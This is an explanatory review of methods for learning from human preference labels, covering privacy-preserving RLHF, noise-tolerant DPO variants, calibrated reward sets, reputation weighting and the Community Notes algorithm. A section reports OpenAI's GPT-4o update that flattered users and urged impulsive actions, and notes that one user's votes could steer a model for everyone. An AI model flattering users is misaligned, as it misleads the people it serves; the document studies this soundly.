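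If each rater supplied four times as many labels, the bound for randomised response would double, while the bound for AUP-RLHF would halve.

However, the theorem doesn't apply to the version that Zhang and colleagues tested. It requires on the order of (mn)² training steps, which would mean billions of steps for their larger experiment, but they made five passes through the data.

### Results at budgets of 3 and 8

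Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B in two experiments. One rewarded positive film reviews, with 2,500 users and 10 labels per user. The other used summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users and 50 labels per user. On both tasks, AUP-RLHF did better than randomised response, user-wise DP-SGD and a third private method.

On the summaries, GPT-4 compared each trained model with the model before preference training. With a privacy budget of 3, every private method won less than half of the comparisons, so skipping preference training would have been better. With a budget of 8, AUP-RLHF's win rate on Gemma rose from 39% to 63%. The results were useful only at the larger budget, which in the worst case lets an attacker be nearly certain.

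Spreading a fixed number of labels over more people reduces noise. With a privacy budget of 3, the measured noise in AUP-RLHF was 0.139 when each user supplied 5 labels and 0.461 when each supplied 50. Barreto and colleagues, who did not consider privacy, concluded that spreading labels over more people also helps with generalising to new people.

AUP-RLHF usually needed much less noise than user-wise DP-SGD, whose figures in those two cases were 0.726 and 1.182. Zhang and colleagues describe this advantage as general, but their own numbers contain an exception. With a budget of 1 and 50 labels per user, AUP-RLHF had slightly more noise, at 2.429 compared with 2.402. (Their printed formula makes the noise grow with the budget, which is backwards, but the measured noise falls as it should.)

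### Does outlier removal discard unusual tastes?

AUP-RLHF takes its outlier removal from *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi and Liu, 2023), which assumes that every user's data come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, a rater would be far from the rest only by chance. Raters with different tastes violate the assumption, and the problem gets worse as they label more, because chance differences between raters shrink while differences in taste stay the same size and stand out more.

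Suppose 90% of raters always prefer the longer answer and 10% always prefer the shorter one, and the two groups' gradients are more than 2τ apart. The average rater has 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the batch nearby, so training continues. But raters in the minority have only 10% of the batch nearby, so AUP-RLHF drops them at every step. If the minority made up 20%, the average would be 68% and training would stop. Apart from a little randomness in the check, training stops when the minority exceeds about 11%.

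Whether this happens in practice depends on τ. At the value the theorem prescribes, no rater could be far enough away to count as an outlier unless raters supplied several thousand labels each. A developer who wants low noise has to choose a smaller τ, which starts to exclude raters with unusual tastes.

The experiments probably don't test this. Every user has exactly the same number of labels, which suggests that the "users" were created by grouping labels for the experiments. If the grouping was random, the users all have the same tastes on average.

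Any private method must hide a preference that only one person has, because a model that learned it could reveal it. But a taste shared by 1,000 out of 10,000 raters would still show up in a noisy average without exposing any of them, so privacy doesn't justify dropping those raters.

AUP-RLHF at least avoids creating a profile. The developer can delete the counts of nearby raters after each step, whereas RE-PO keeps a reliability score throughout training.

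### Making only the reward model private

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) add noise when training the reward model but not when training the language model afterwards. They rely on post-processing, the property that anything computed from a private result without going back to the data is just as private. Once the reward model is private, the developer can use it to choose among responses from a public language model as often as needed without weakening the privacy guarantee.

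The reward model is also easier to protect. Private training has to limit how much one example can change the parameters. In DPO, an example can produce a very large change if the language model assigns a very low probability to a response. Cho and Sun train only the last layer of the reward model, where the size of the features limits in advance how much any example can change the parameters.

The experiments used 40,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, with 8,000 of them kept for testing. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each method ranked the preferred response higher. DP-DPO adds noise to DPO, and DP-RLHF adds it to both stages of RLHF.

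| Method | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | 58.93 | 59.44 | 59.69 |
| DP-RLHF | 53.02 | 52.85 | 52.82 |
| DP-DPO | 51.86 | 51.92 | 51.99 |

The comparison favours the private reward model because the methods were scored differently. The reward model ranked responses by reward, which is what it was trained to do. For the other two methods, Cho and Sun checked whether the language model gave the preferred response a higher total probability. Long responses have low total probabilities whatever their quality, so a language model could write better answers and still do badly on this test.

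The reward model's accuracy hardly changed when the privacy budget quadrupled, so noise probably wasn't the main limit. Cho and Sun suggest that a single trained layer on top of a fixed model can't do much better. In simulations where they could measure the quality of the final choices, their method usually matched or beat the others, but DP-DPO did better with only 100 labels and a weak drift penalty.

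The guarantee protects a single interaction (a prompt, two responses and a label), not a person who supplied many. If 20 workers supplied 80% of the 32,000 training pairs, roughly the imbalance at one stage of Anthropic's project, each would account for 1,280 pairs on average. A privacy budget of 0.5 per interaction would then add up to 640 per worker.

Developers can also add the noise later, when the system chooses an answer. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) generate several responses, add random noise to their reward scores and return the response with the highest noisy score. In one of their examples, a single person's data can change any score by at most 0.1. A privacy budget of 0.8 per answer then requires a noise scale of 0.25. If two responses have scores 0.5 apart, the system picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time.

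The noise can even help, because a system that always picks the top-scoring response will often pick one that the reward model has overrated. Jain and colleagues show that, above a certain privacy budget, privacy requires no more noise than is already needed to counter this overrating. Their formula puts the threshold at about 0.8 in the example, but it depends on quantities that a developer can't usually measure. Every answer also uses up more of the budget. Jain and colleagues offer a second method that makes the budget last longer, but a reward model trained privately can score any number of answers without using any more of it.

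### Private prompts and the developer's own copy

Chowdhury et al. and Zhang et al. protect only the labels and treat the prompts and responses as public. This is reasonable when a company pays raters to judge prompts from a published collection, but not when people vote on answers to their own questions, because their prompts can reveal far more than their votes. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease.

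*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) raises the same objection and proposes replacing the real data. Its method groups the preference data into clusters, trains a private reward model for each one, and uses these models to label responses to public prompts. The developer can then train on the artificial labels without exposing the original conversations. Because there are several reward models, the artificial data can also reflect more than one set of tastes.

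Central privacy protects only what the developer releases. The developer still holds every true label, so central privacy would not have protected the workers whose records leaked from Scale AI and Mercor. Local privacy would at least make stolen labels less informative.

User-level privacy even gives the developer a reason to keep rater identifiers. The developer must know which labels came from the same rater before AUP-RLHF can average them, and someone who works under two identifiers gets only half the protection. The developer could instead accept a single label from each rater. Protecting that label then protects everything the rater chose, and the developer needs to record only who has already taken part. But the developer can learn almost nothing about a rater's reliability from a single label.

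### Limited influence and unequal trust

Reliability weighting gives some raters more influence than others, while user-level privacy limits how much influence any rater can have. Suppose 1,000 raters vote +1 or −1, and the developer publishes the average with a privacy budget of 1. With equal weights, one rater can change the average by at most 0.002, and the usual method adds noise of about 0.003. If ten trusted experts instead share half the total weight equally, each can change the average by 0.1, so the noise has to be 50 times larger, or about 0.14. The sampling error in the unweighted vote was about 0.03, so the experts would have to be far better than the other raters to make up for the noise.

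Cummings and colleagues found a compromise for a similar problem, estimating an average across people who supply different amounts of data. Before dividing by the total, they give each person the weight

min(1/s², T/s)

where s is the standard error of that person's own average and T is a cap. A high cap makes good use of people with precise averages, and a low one reduces the noise. They choose T to minimise the total error, and prove that under certain conditions privacy then adds little to the error that would exist anyway.

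Their analysis also shows that a cap can be useful even when privacy isn't a concern. If people's true averages typically differ by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best estimate counts even someone who supplies 10,000 data points as no more than about 100, because they all come from one person.

These weights, though, depend on how much data people supply, not on whether they are careful or honest. Reliability scores are harder to make private because in RE-PO and RGPO they depend on how raters compare with one another. Changing one rater's labels therefore changes other raters' scores, even if the first rater's weight is capped. Like AUP-RLHF, the method of Cummings and colleagues pulls in extreme values, which would reduce the influence of unusual tastes.

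Research on crowdsourcing has combined privacy with estimates of reliability. *Towards Differentially Private Truth Discovery for Crowd Sensing Systems* (2018) still gives more weight to users with better information, but uses numerical measurements instead of choices. *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2018) adds noise to workers' answers, then estimates each worker's quality from the noisy answers.

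User-level privacy can easily add enough noise to preference labels to hide the difference between good and bad raters. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and each gives 100 labels under a total privacy budget of 3. After randomised response, their labels are right 50.6% and 50.1% of the time. The standard error with 100 labels is 5 percentage points, so the developer can't tell the two raters apart.

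No published method appears to combine reliability weights with user-level privacy in RLHF. Reliability scores based on repeated questions might be the easiest to start with, because a change in one rater's answers would alter only that rater's score. If the developer also capped every weight at twice the average, the noise would need to be only about twice as large as with equal weights.

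## Learning without rater identifiers: noise-tolerant losses and calibrated rewards

A developer who never records which labels came from the same person has no rater profiles to leak or explain, but must still decide how to handle disagreement between raters. Some methods treat disagreement as error and change the loss to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Others treat it as a real difference between people and train several reward models whose disagreements roughly match those of the raters.

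### Label smoothing

Label smoothing assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. It trains on a mixture of the recorded choice and its opposite:

loss = −[(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)]

As before, p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. This loss is RE-PO's with the weight w fixed at 1 − ε for every label. If ε is 0.2, the loss is lowest at p = 0.8, so a single label can't push the model past 80% certainty. The DPO version is called conservative DPO, or cDPO.

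The cap prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the errors. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and 20% of labels are flipped. The share of labels for A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Plain DPO learns this 68%, while label smoothing learns 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 61%, which is even further from the true 80%.

### rDPO: correcting for a known error rate

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects in the opposite direction. Its method, rDPO, uses a loss whose average over random label errors equals the loss on the correct label.

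Let a be the ordinary loss when the label is A, and b the ordinary loss when it is B. The new losses, x for a recorded A and y for a recorded B, have to satisfy two equations, one for each possible correct label:

(1 − ε)x + εy = a

(1 − ε)y + εx = b

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates y:

x = [(1 − ε)a − εb] / (1 − 2ε)

With an error rate of 20%, x is 1.33a − 0.33b. In the South African example, where the reward gap was 1, the ordinary losses were 0.31 for the correct choice and 1.31 for the wrong one, and the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, the ordinary loss on a correct label. In the other example, rDPO turns the observed 68% back into (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%.

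Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that, at a label error rate of ε, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs when all labels are correct. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

rDPO also works only on average. The minus sign in the formula means the loss on a single label keeps falling, with no lower limit, as the model becomes more certain of that label. If a pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit that pair on its own, rDPO pushes the model towards certainty even when the label is wrong. The errors cancel only if the model has to treat many similar pairs alike.

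The developer also needs to know the error rate. In randomised response the software sets it, but nobody knows how often human raters make mistakes. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best.

In the main rDPO experiment, models learned to write positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored the results from 0 to 1. The researchers flipped 40% of the training labels. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO trained on correct labels. DPO trained on the flipped labels scored 0.88, and cDPO scored 0.83. But the flips were random, as the method assumes, whereas people's mistakes tend to cluster on hard questions.

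### Hölder-DPO: ignoring implausible labels

rDPO strengthens the pull of every label, including those that the model finds implausible. Hölder-DPO, from Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, makes the most implausible labels count for almost nothing. At its default setting, the loss is

loss = 2p³ − 3p²

This loss runs from 0 when p is 0 to −1 when p is 1, whereas DPO's loss has no upper limit. The table shows how strongly one label moves the reward gap towards the recorded choice, calculated from the formulas assuming a 20% error rate for label smoothing and rDPO.

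| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | Hölder-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.0006 |

Statisticians call a method "redescending" if the influence of a wrong data point falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and that DPO, cDPO and rDPO don't.

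The loss hides minority preferences, though, because a 51/49 split and a unanimous vote have the same ideal prediction. The losses for the two possible labels on a pair always add up to −1, so if 51% of labels favour A, the average loss is lowest when the model is certain that A is better. This comes from an approximation that Fujisawa and colleagues used in training and call coarse. With the exact formula, the ideal prediction would be 51%.

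Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of wrong labels without any checked examples. If wrong labels have almost no influence, the trained model fits only the correct ones, and a scale factor in the formula measures the share of the data that is correct. For Anthropic's comparisons, the estimate was about 25% wrong. It is hard to know how far to trust this figure, because in the film-review test the estimates were accurate up to a true error rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default setting gave 24%, and other settings gave from 25% to 44%.

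Some of the suspect labels were not clearly mistakes. When Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the removed examples, they found many harmful requests where both responses supplied the information instead of refusing. A rater who wanted a refusal had no basis for preferring either response, and an abstain option might have shown this. Removing the suspect labels still improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4.

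### RE-PO with one shared reliability

Cao and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 to compare RE-PO without identifiers, in which all labels share one reliability score, with the other noise-tolerant losses. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
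| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1 | 39.3 |
| RE-PO, one shared reliability | 35.5 | 44.1 |

On Mistral, the 7.0-point gain over DPO is larger than the 3.0 points RE-PO gained with MultiPref's 227 identified raters. This could suggest that identifiers are useless or even harmful.

But the labels in the run without identifiers came from reward models, not people. The data came from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), in which the Mistral model itself generated five responses to each prompt. A reward model called PairRM scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked the responses in the Llama data. Each dataset therefore had a single labeller, so identifiers couldn't have added anything.

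PairRM, rather than a human rater, preferred the response with the invented exercises, to which RE-PO gave a weight of 0.037. The experiment therefore shows that RE-PO can discount a reward model's mistakes, but it provides little evidence about how RE-PO handles labels from people, who differ from one another in ways that a single program can't reproduce.

The two runs also used different prompts and responses, and the 7.0 points came from the best starting reliability. With the other starting values, RE-PO gained about as much as on MultiPref. With three other losses on Mistral, it gained between 1.3 and 2.1 points. On Llama, by contrast, the gain was larger on MultiPref. Measuring the value of identifiers would require a run on MultiPref with one shared reliability, which is missing from these comparisons.

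### What identifiers add

Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and another 55%, and they disagree about a pair that could go either way. There are two possibilities:

- The first rater is right and the second wrong, with probability 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4275.
- The first rater is wrong and the second right, with probability 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275.

The first rater is therefore right with probability 0.4275/0.455, or 94%. Without identifiers, the developer knows only that the average reliability is 0.75, so the two raters are equally likely to be right.

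A shared reliability score gives the chance that a randomly chosen label is right, but a developer can't use it to decide which rater to follow when two disagree. Cao and colleagues defend the shared score as a reasonable simplification because a mixed pool has an effective reliability equal to the average. If one rater is right 95% of the time and another 55%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 45.5% of pairs. A developer who can identify the raters can follow the better one and be right 95% of the time, compared with 75% without that knowledge.

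Identifiers help even when each pair has only one label. On an evenly split question, a label from a rater with reliability η carries (2η − 1)² times as much information as a perfect one, by the same formula as for randomised response. That is 0.81 for a rater who is 95% reliable and 0.01 for one who is 55% reliable, an average of 0.41. A developer without identifiers who treats every label as 75% reliable gets 0.25 from each, and would need 64% more labels to reach the same precision.

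The advantage shrinks quickly when raters are more alike. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, the two figures are 0.26 and 0.25, and 4% more labels make up the difference. Buying those labels may well be cheaper than protecting a file on every rater, especially since these figures assume the developer knows each reliability exactly.

### Reward functions that split like the raters

More labels don't help when raters want different things. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the disagreement and training a small set of reward functions to reproduce it.

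Each function in the set has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For any pair of responses, let p̂ be the total weight of the functions that score A above B, and p* the fraction of raters who prefer A. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses. In this definition ε is an error limit and no longer the share of wrong labels.

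Suppose 70% of raters prefer a short answer about descaling a kettle and 30% prefer a long one. Two functions can match this split exactly if the one that prefers the short answer has a weight of 0.7 and the one that prefers the long answer has a weight of 0.3. A single function must rank one answer higher, so p̂, its predicted share of raters who prefer the short answer, is 1 or 0, and the squared error is at least 0.3² = 0.09.

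The developer then trains a separate language model with each function. The developer can show users answers from all the models, combine them into one, choose a model that fits the user's stated preference, or pick a model at random according to the weights. None of these options requires a record of anyone's past votes.

The vote shares don't determine the set of functions, however. Suppose raters also judge a second pair, and 70% prefer plain language to technical language. Two quite different sets match both votes:

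| Preferred answers | Weight in set 1 | Weight in set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Short and technical | 0 | 0.3 |
| Long and plain | 0 | 0.3 |
| Long and technical | 0.3 | 0 |

In the first set, the same people want both long and technical answers, while in the second nobody wants both. Only labels linked to the same rater could show which set is true, for the same kind of reason that anonymous votes can't distinguish raters who are guessing from raters split into firm camps. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any set that matches the votes.

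### How many functions are enough

Halpern and colleagues prove that 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error to at most ε. Suppose k raters are picked at random and each one's preferences are used as a reward function. If 70% of all raters prefer A, the share among the k who prefer A has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3/k. For any split, the error is at most 1/(4k). Since the average over all possible draws is within this limit, at least one draw must be too. With 25 functions, the limit is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, regardless of the population's size.

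The proof shows that a good small set exists, but it doesn't show how to find one, because nobody can observe a rater's preferences over every possible response. A second theorem shows that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP, even with one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of responses.

Most pairs also have only a few raters, so the observed vote shares are noisy. If the true split is 70/30 and four people vote, the observed share has a variance of 0.21/4, or about 0.05, five times the error limit in the last example. Halpern and colleagues show that this sampling noise adds the same amount to the expected error of every set, so it doesn't favour a worse set over a better one. By their formula, this is true even with one vote per pair, although they train only on pairs with several. The number of pairs required grows with the number of functions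 and their complexity.

### Matching the votes in practice

Halpern and colleagues build a set of reward models by training one at a time. The first is trained on the vote shares. In the kettle example, it would score the short answer higher, overstating support for that answer by 0.3. The next model is trained on this remaining error, which pushes it towards the long answer, and the method then recalculates all the weights. Because each new model is trained on whatever error remains, it can combine the losing sides of unrelated disagreements into a "viewpoint" that no actual person holds.

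The researchers built sets of up to eight models from Llama 3 8B and tested them on four datasets. They compared each set with an ideal single function that always picks the majority's answer. Sets of two to four models had lower error than this function on new prompts in all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at about six models.

That is an easy target when raters are closely divided. If a share p of raters is in the majority, always picking the majority's answer has a squared error of (1 − p)², while predicting a 50/50 split for every pair has an error of (p − ½)². The first error minus the second is ¾ − p. Two exactly opposite functions with equal weights always predict a 50/50 split, so they would beat the ideal single function without learning anything whenever the average majority is below 75%.

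| Dataset | Labels per pair | Average majority | Always-majority error minus 50/50 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 people | 63% | +0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 people | 74% | +0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 7.6 people | 84% | −0.09 |

The strongest evidence is therefore the result on the Reddit summaries, where guessing 50/50 would have done clearly worse than following the majority. Comparing against the probabilities of one ordinary reward model would be more useful. Such a model can predict a 70/30 split from a reward gap of 0.85, although a language model trained on its scores will still tend to give the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues rule out this comparison by counting only which response a function ranks first.

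They also checked whether the models in a set differ from one another. Each model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings clearly differed, though less on the Reddit data than elsewhere. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that five models ranked highest were all cautious but differed in emphasis. One stressed moral guidance, while another described some parts as historically confirmed and others as symbolic. These differences don't show that each model represents an identifiable group of raters.

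### An earlier method: a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, represented disagreement within one reward model. Their model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

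where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, A wins 84% of the time. Doubling both standard deviations reduces this to 69%.

The wide curves are meant to reveal hidden context, which is anything that affected the labels but isn't in the model's input. The test used Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which labels were which. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone, and 53% with both kinds mixed together.

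Using the spread can make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, each with a safe and a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. A version of the new model that used a score near the bottom of each response's range did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

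This method and pairwise calibration suit different purposes. A range of scores shows that a response is contested, but not whether the people who dislike it also share other tastes, so it can't produce separate models for users to choose from. The method also treats both rater noise and real differences as hidden context. The distinction matters less for a cautious system, because a response that confuses raters and one that offends some of them may both be worth avoiding. The cause of disagreement matters much more with a set of reward functions, because they are used to train models to act on that disagreement.

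### Is carelessness a viewpoint?

The main objection to calibrated rewards is that they treat mistakes as minority opinions. Suppose every rater would pick the correct answer to a factual question after careful reading, but each picks the wrong one by mistake 20% of the time. The votes will split about 80/20 on every such pair. A calibrated set of reward functions can match that split by giving a weight of 0.2 to a function that always prefers the wrong answer. No rater behaves this way, since each is right 80% of the time. If the developer then picks a model at random by weight for each answer, one answer in five will come from a model that learned to prefer falsehoods.

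Halpern and colleagues don't claim to avoid this. They write that their goal is "to reproduce the observed preference fractions rather than denoise them".

Their closest reply is a theorem about outliers. It compares how often a function disagrees with a randomly chosen rater to the lowest rate any function could achieve. In a well-calibrated set, functions that disagree more than β times this lowest rate, plus a small allowance, can hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. The developer can remove them with a limited loss of calibration. In the example, the best function disagrees with raters 20% of the time and the one that favors falsehoods 80%, so a cutoff of three times the lowest rate would remove the second function.

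But the same cutoff would remove a real minority. If 20% of people always preferred short answers and nobody made mistakes, all these numbers would be the same. The theorem is also of little use when raters are closely divided. On MultiPref, even the best function must disagree with raters at least 37% of the time. A cutoff of three times that rate is more than 100%, so no function could count as an outlier.

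Letting users choose a model would sometimes help, because few people would knowingly keep one that prefers wrong answers. But users who asked a question because they didn't know the answer may not notice when the model gets it wrong. It would be safer to use calibrated rewards only for matters of taste and to treat disagreement about facts as error, in line with Coyne's advice to separate the dimensions of a rating task.

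A developer could also combine the two approaches by correcting the vote shares before calibrating to them. With a slip rate of 20%, rDPO's arithmetic turns an observed 80/20 split into 100/0 and an observed 62/38 split into 70/30. The developer could estimate the slip rate by asking raters some questions twice. A rater with a firm preference who slips 20% of the time will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of repeats, and to measure this, the developer only needs to link the two answers briefly.

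This correction still assumes that raters slip at the same rate on every question and have a firm preference each time they vote. If nobody slipped on a pair and 20% of raters preferred the less popular answer, the correction would erase their preference.

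## Users who vote to steer a model: reputation weights and medians

Unlike most paid raters, users who vote on a chatbot's answers also use the resulting model, so some of them have a reason to steer it. Reliability weights such as RE-PO's treat wrong labels as honest errors, so they are a poor defence against people who vote to steer the model.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names users' votes as one likely cause of this behaviour. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal,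 which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Votes also didn't reveal the problem before release. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

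Many users like flattery, so this bias doesn't average out across raters the way individual mistakes do. Suppose the more flattering answer is always worse, and users pick it 60% of the time. Collecting more votes would only give the developer a more precise estimate of that 60%. Methods that score raters by their agreement with others would give the highest reliability scores to the users who choose flattery most often. The developer has to use something other than the votes to correct the bias. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and test for flattery before each release.

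*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves, though, that raters can prefer agreeing answers most of the time while the learned reward is lower for those answers on average. For example, suppose nine agreeing answers each beat a neutral one 60% of the time, and a tenth loses to it 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the votes. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the nine answers each have a reward only 0.41 above the neutral answer's, while the tenth's is 4.60 below it, so the agreeing answers average 0.09 below the neutral one.

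Users who deliberately vote to steer a model are a separate problem. Researchers showed in 2025 that a single ordinary user's votes could change a language model's behaviour for everyone.

### Weights that reward honest forecasts

One defence is to give raters more influence if their past answers turned out to be right. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose such a reputation weight. In each round, for example each week, raters report how likely it is that response A is better than response B. The system averages their reports by weight and trains the model on the result. Later it learns which response really was better and updates every rater's weight:

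new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The outcome is 1 if A was better and 0 if B was, and α sets how harsh the penalty is. Every rater starts with a weight of 1. All weights then shrink, but accurate raters' weights shrink more slowly.

The squared error matters because raters minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. A rater who thinks A has a 70% chance of being better and reports 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming to be certain of A would raise this to 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

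Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. In their later paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), Hao and Duan describe a system that gives a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting it honestly, but 0.6 for reporting 80%. Hao and Duan also prove that weights estimated by EM, the procedure behind RGPO, aren't safe from strategic raters, who can appear more reliable by siding with the majority.

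The proof of honesty covers only raters who want the largest possible weight. In a weighted average, a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight, and so also on how much everyone else loses. For example, two raters might have equal weights and an α of 0.4, with one always reporting that A is certain to win. If the other believes that A has a 70% chance, they get the largest expected share in the next round by reporting about 67%, so the incentive to lie is small in this case.

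Hao and Duan also prove that the system's total squared error after T rounds with N raters exceeds the best single rater's by at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

The average excess per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. A system that ignored its raters and always reported 50% would have a squared error of 0.25. With 100 raters, the guaranteed maximum excess doesn't fall below 0.25 per round until round 332, after more than six years of weekly updates. Actual performance may be much better than the guarantee. In a simulation with five raters and 100 rounds, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy, but a computer had generated both the raters' opinions and the outcomes at random.

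A bigger difficulty is that the system in the 2024 paper learns the outcomes from customers' experience with the model. If customers enjoy flattery, raters who predict that flattery will win gain influence. The 2026 paper limits the method to questions whose answers someone can check later, such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can show. This excludes questions of taste, which have no such answer, and Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks also lack this kind of check.

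The stored profile is a single number per rater, but the system must keep it linked to that rater from round to round. The system must also store each report, linked to its rater, until the outcome is known.

### Approval from both sides: Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, faces a similar problem with Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could decide which notes appear. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the solution that Twitter adopted, using the programme's original name. Their algorithm predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

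rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of rater u. The rater's position, f_u, and the note's position, f_n, are points on a single scale that the algorithm infers from the ratings alone, so raters don't have to state their politics. If both positions are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for leniency and position. In the 2022 version, X showed a note to the public if i_n was at least 0.40.

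Suppose μ is 0.4, no rater is especially lenient, and raters have positions of 1 or −1. If 85% of the raters on each side call a note helpful, the note's position can't explain the approval, because any position that raised one side's predicted ratings would lower the other's. The note's helpfulness has to account for the whole difference of 0.45 between 0.85 and μ, so the note appears.

Now suppose that all the raters are at position 1, and again 85% approve. Either term could explain the extra 0.45. The algorithm penalises large values, and its penalty on helpfulness is five times its penalty on position. The cheapest explanation therefore assigns about 0.375 to position and only 0.075 to helpfulness, and the note stays hidden. (These figures ignore a slight pull of all the estimates towards zero.)

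In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats rated notes chosen by this kind of algorithm about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. The algorithm can also be too strict. It suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes in simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

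To do this, X has to keep a record of each rater's ratings and estimate the rater's leniency and position. The 2022 version also calculated how often each rater's early ratings matched the notes' provisional status, and ignored raters who matched less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters.

The remaining raters all have the same influence on a note's helpfulness once the algorithm has allowed for their position. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add a number for each rater that measures how closely the rest of that person's ratings follow the estimated quality of the notes. On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on widely rated notes. They measured accuracy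 by closeness to the estimate from all the ratings, because nobody knows a note's true quality.

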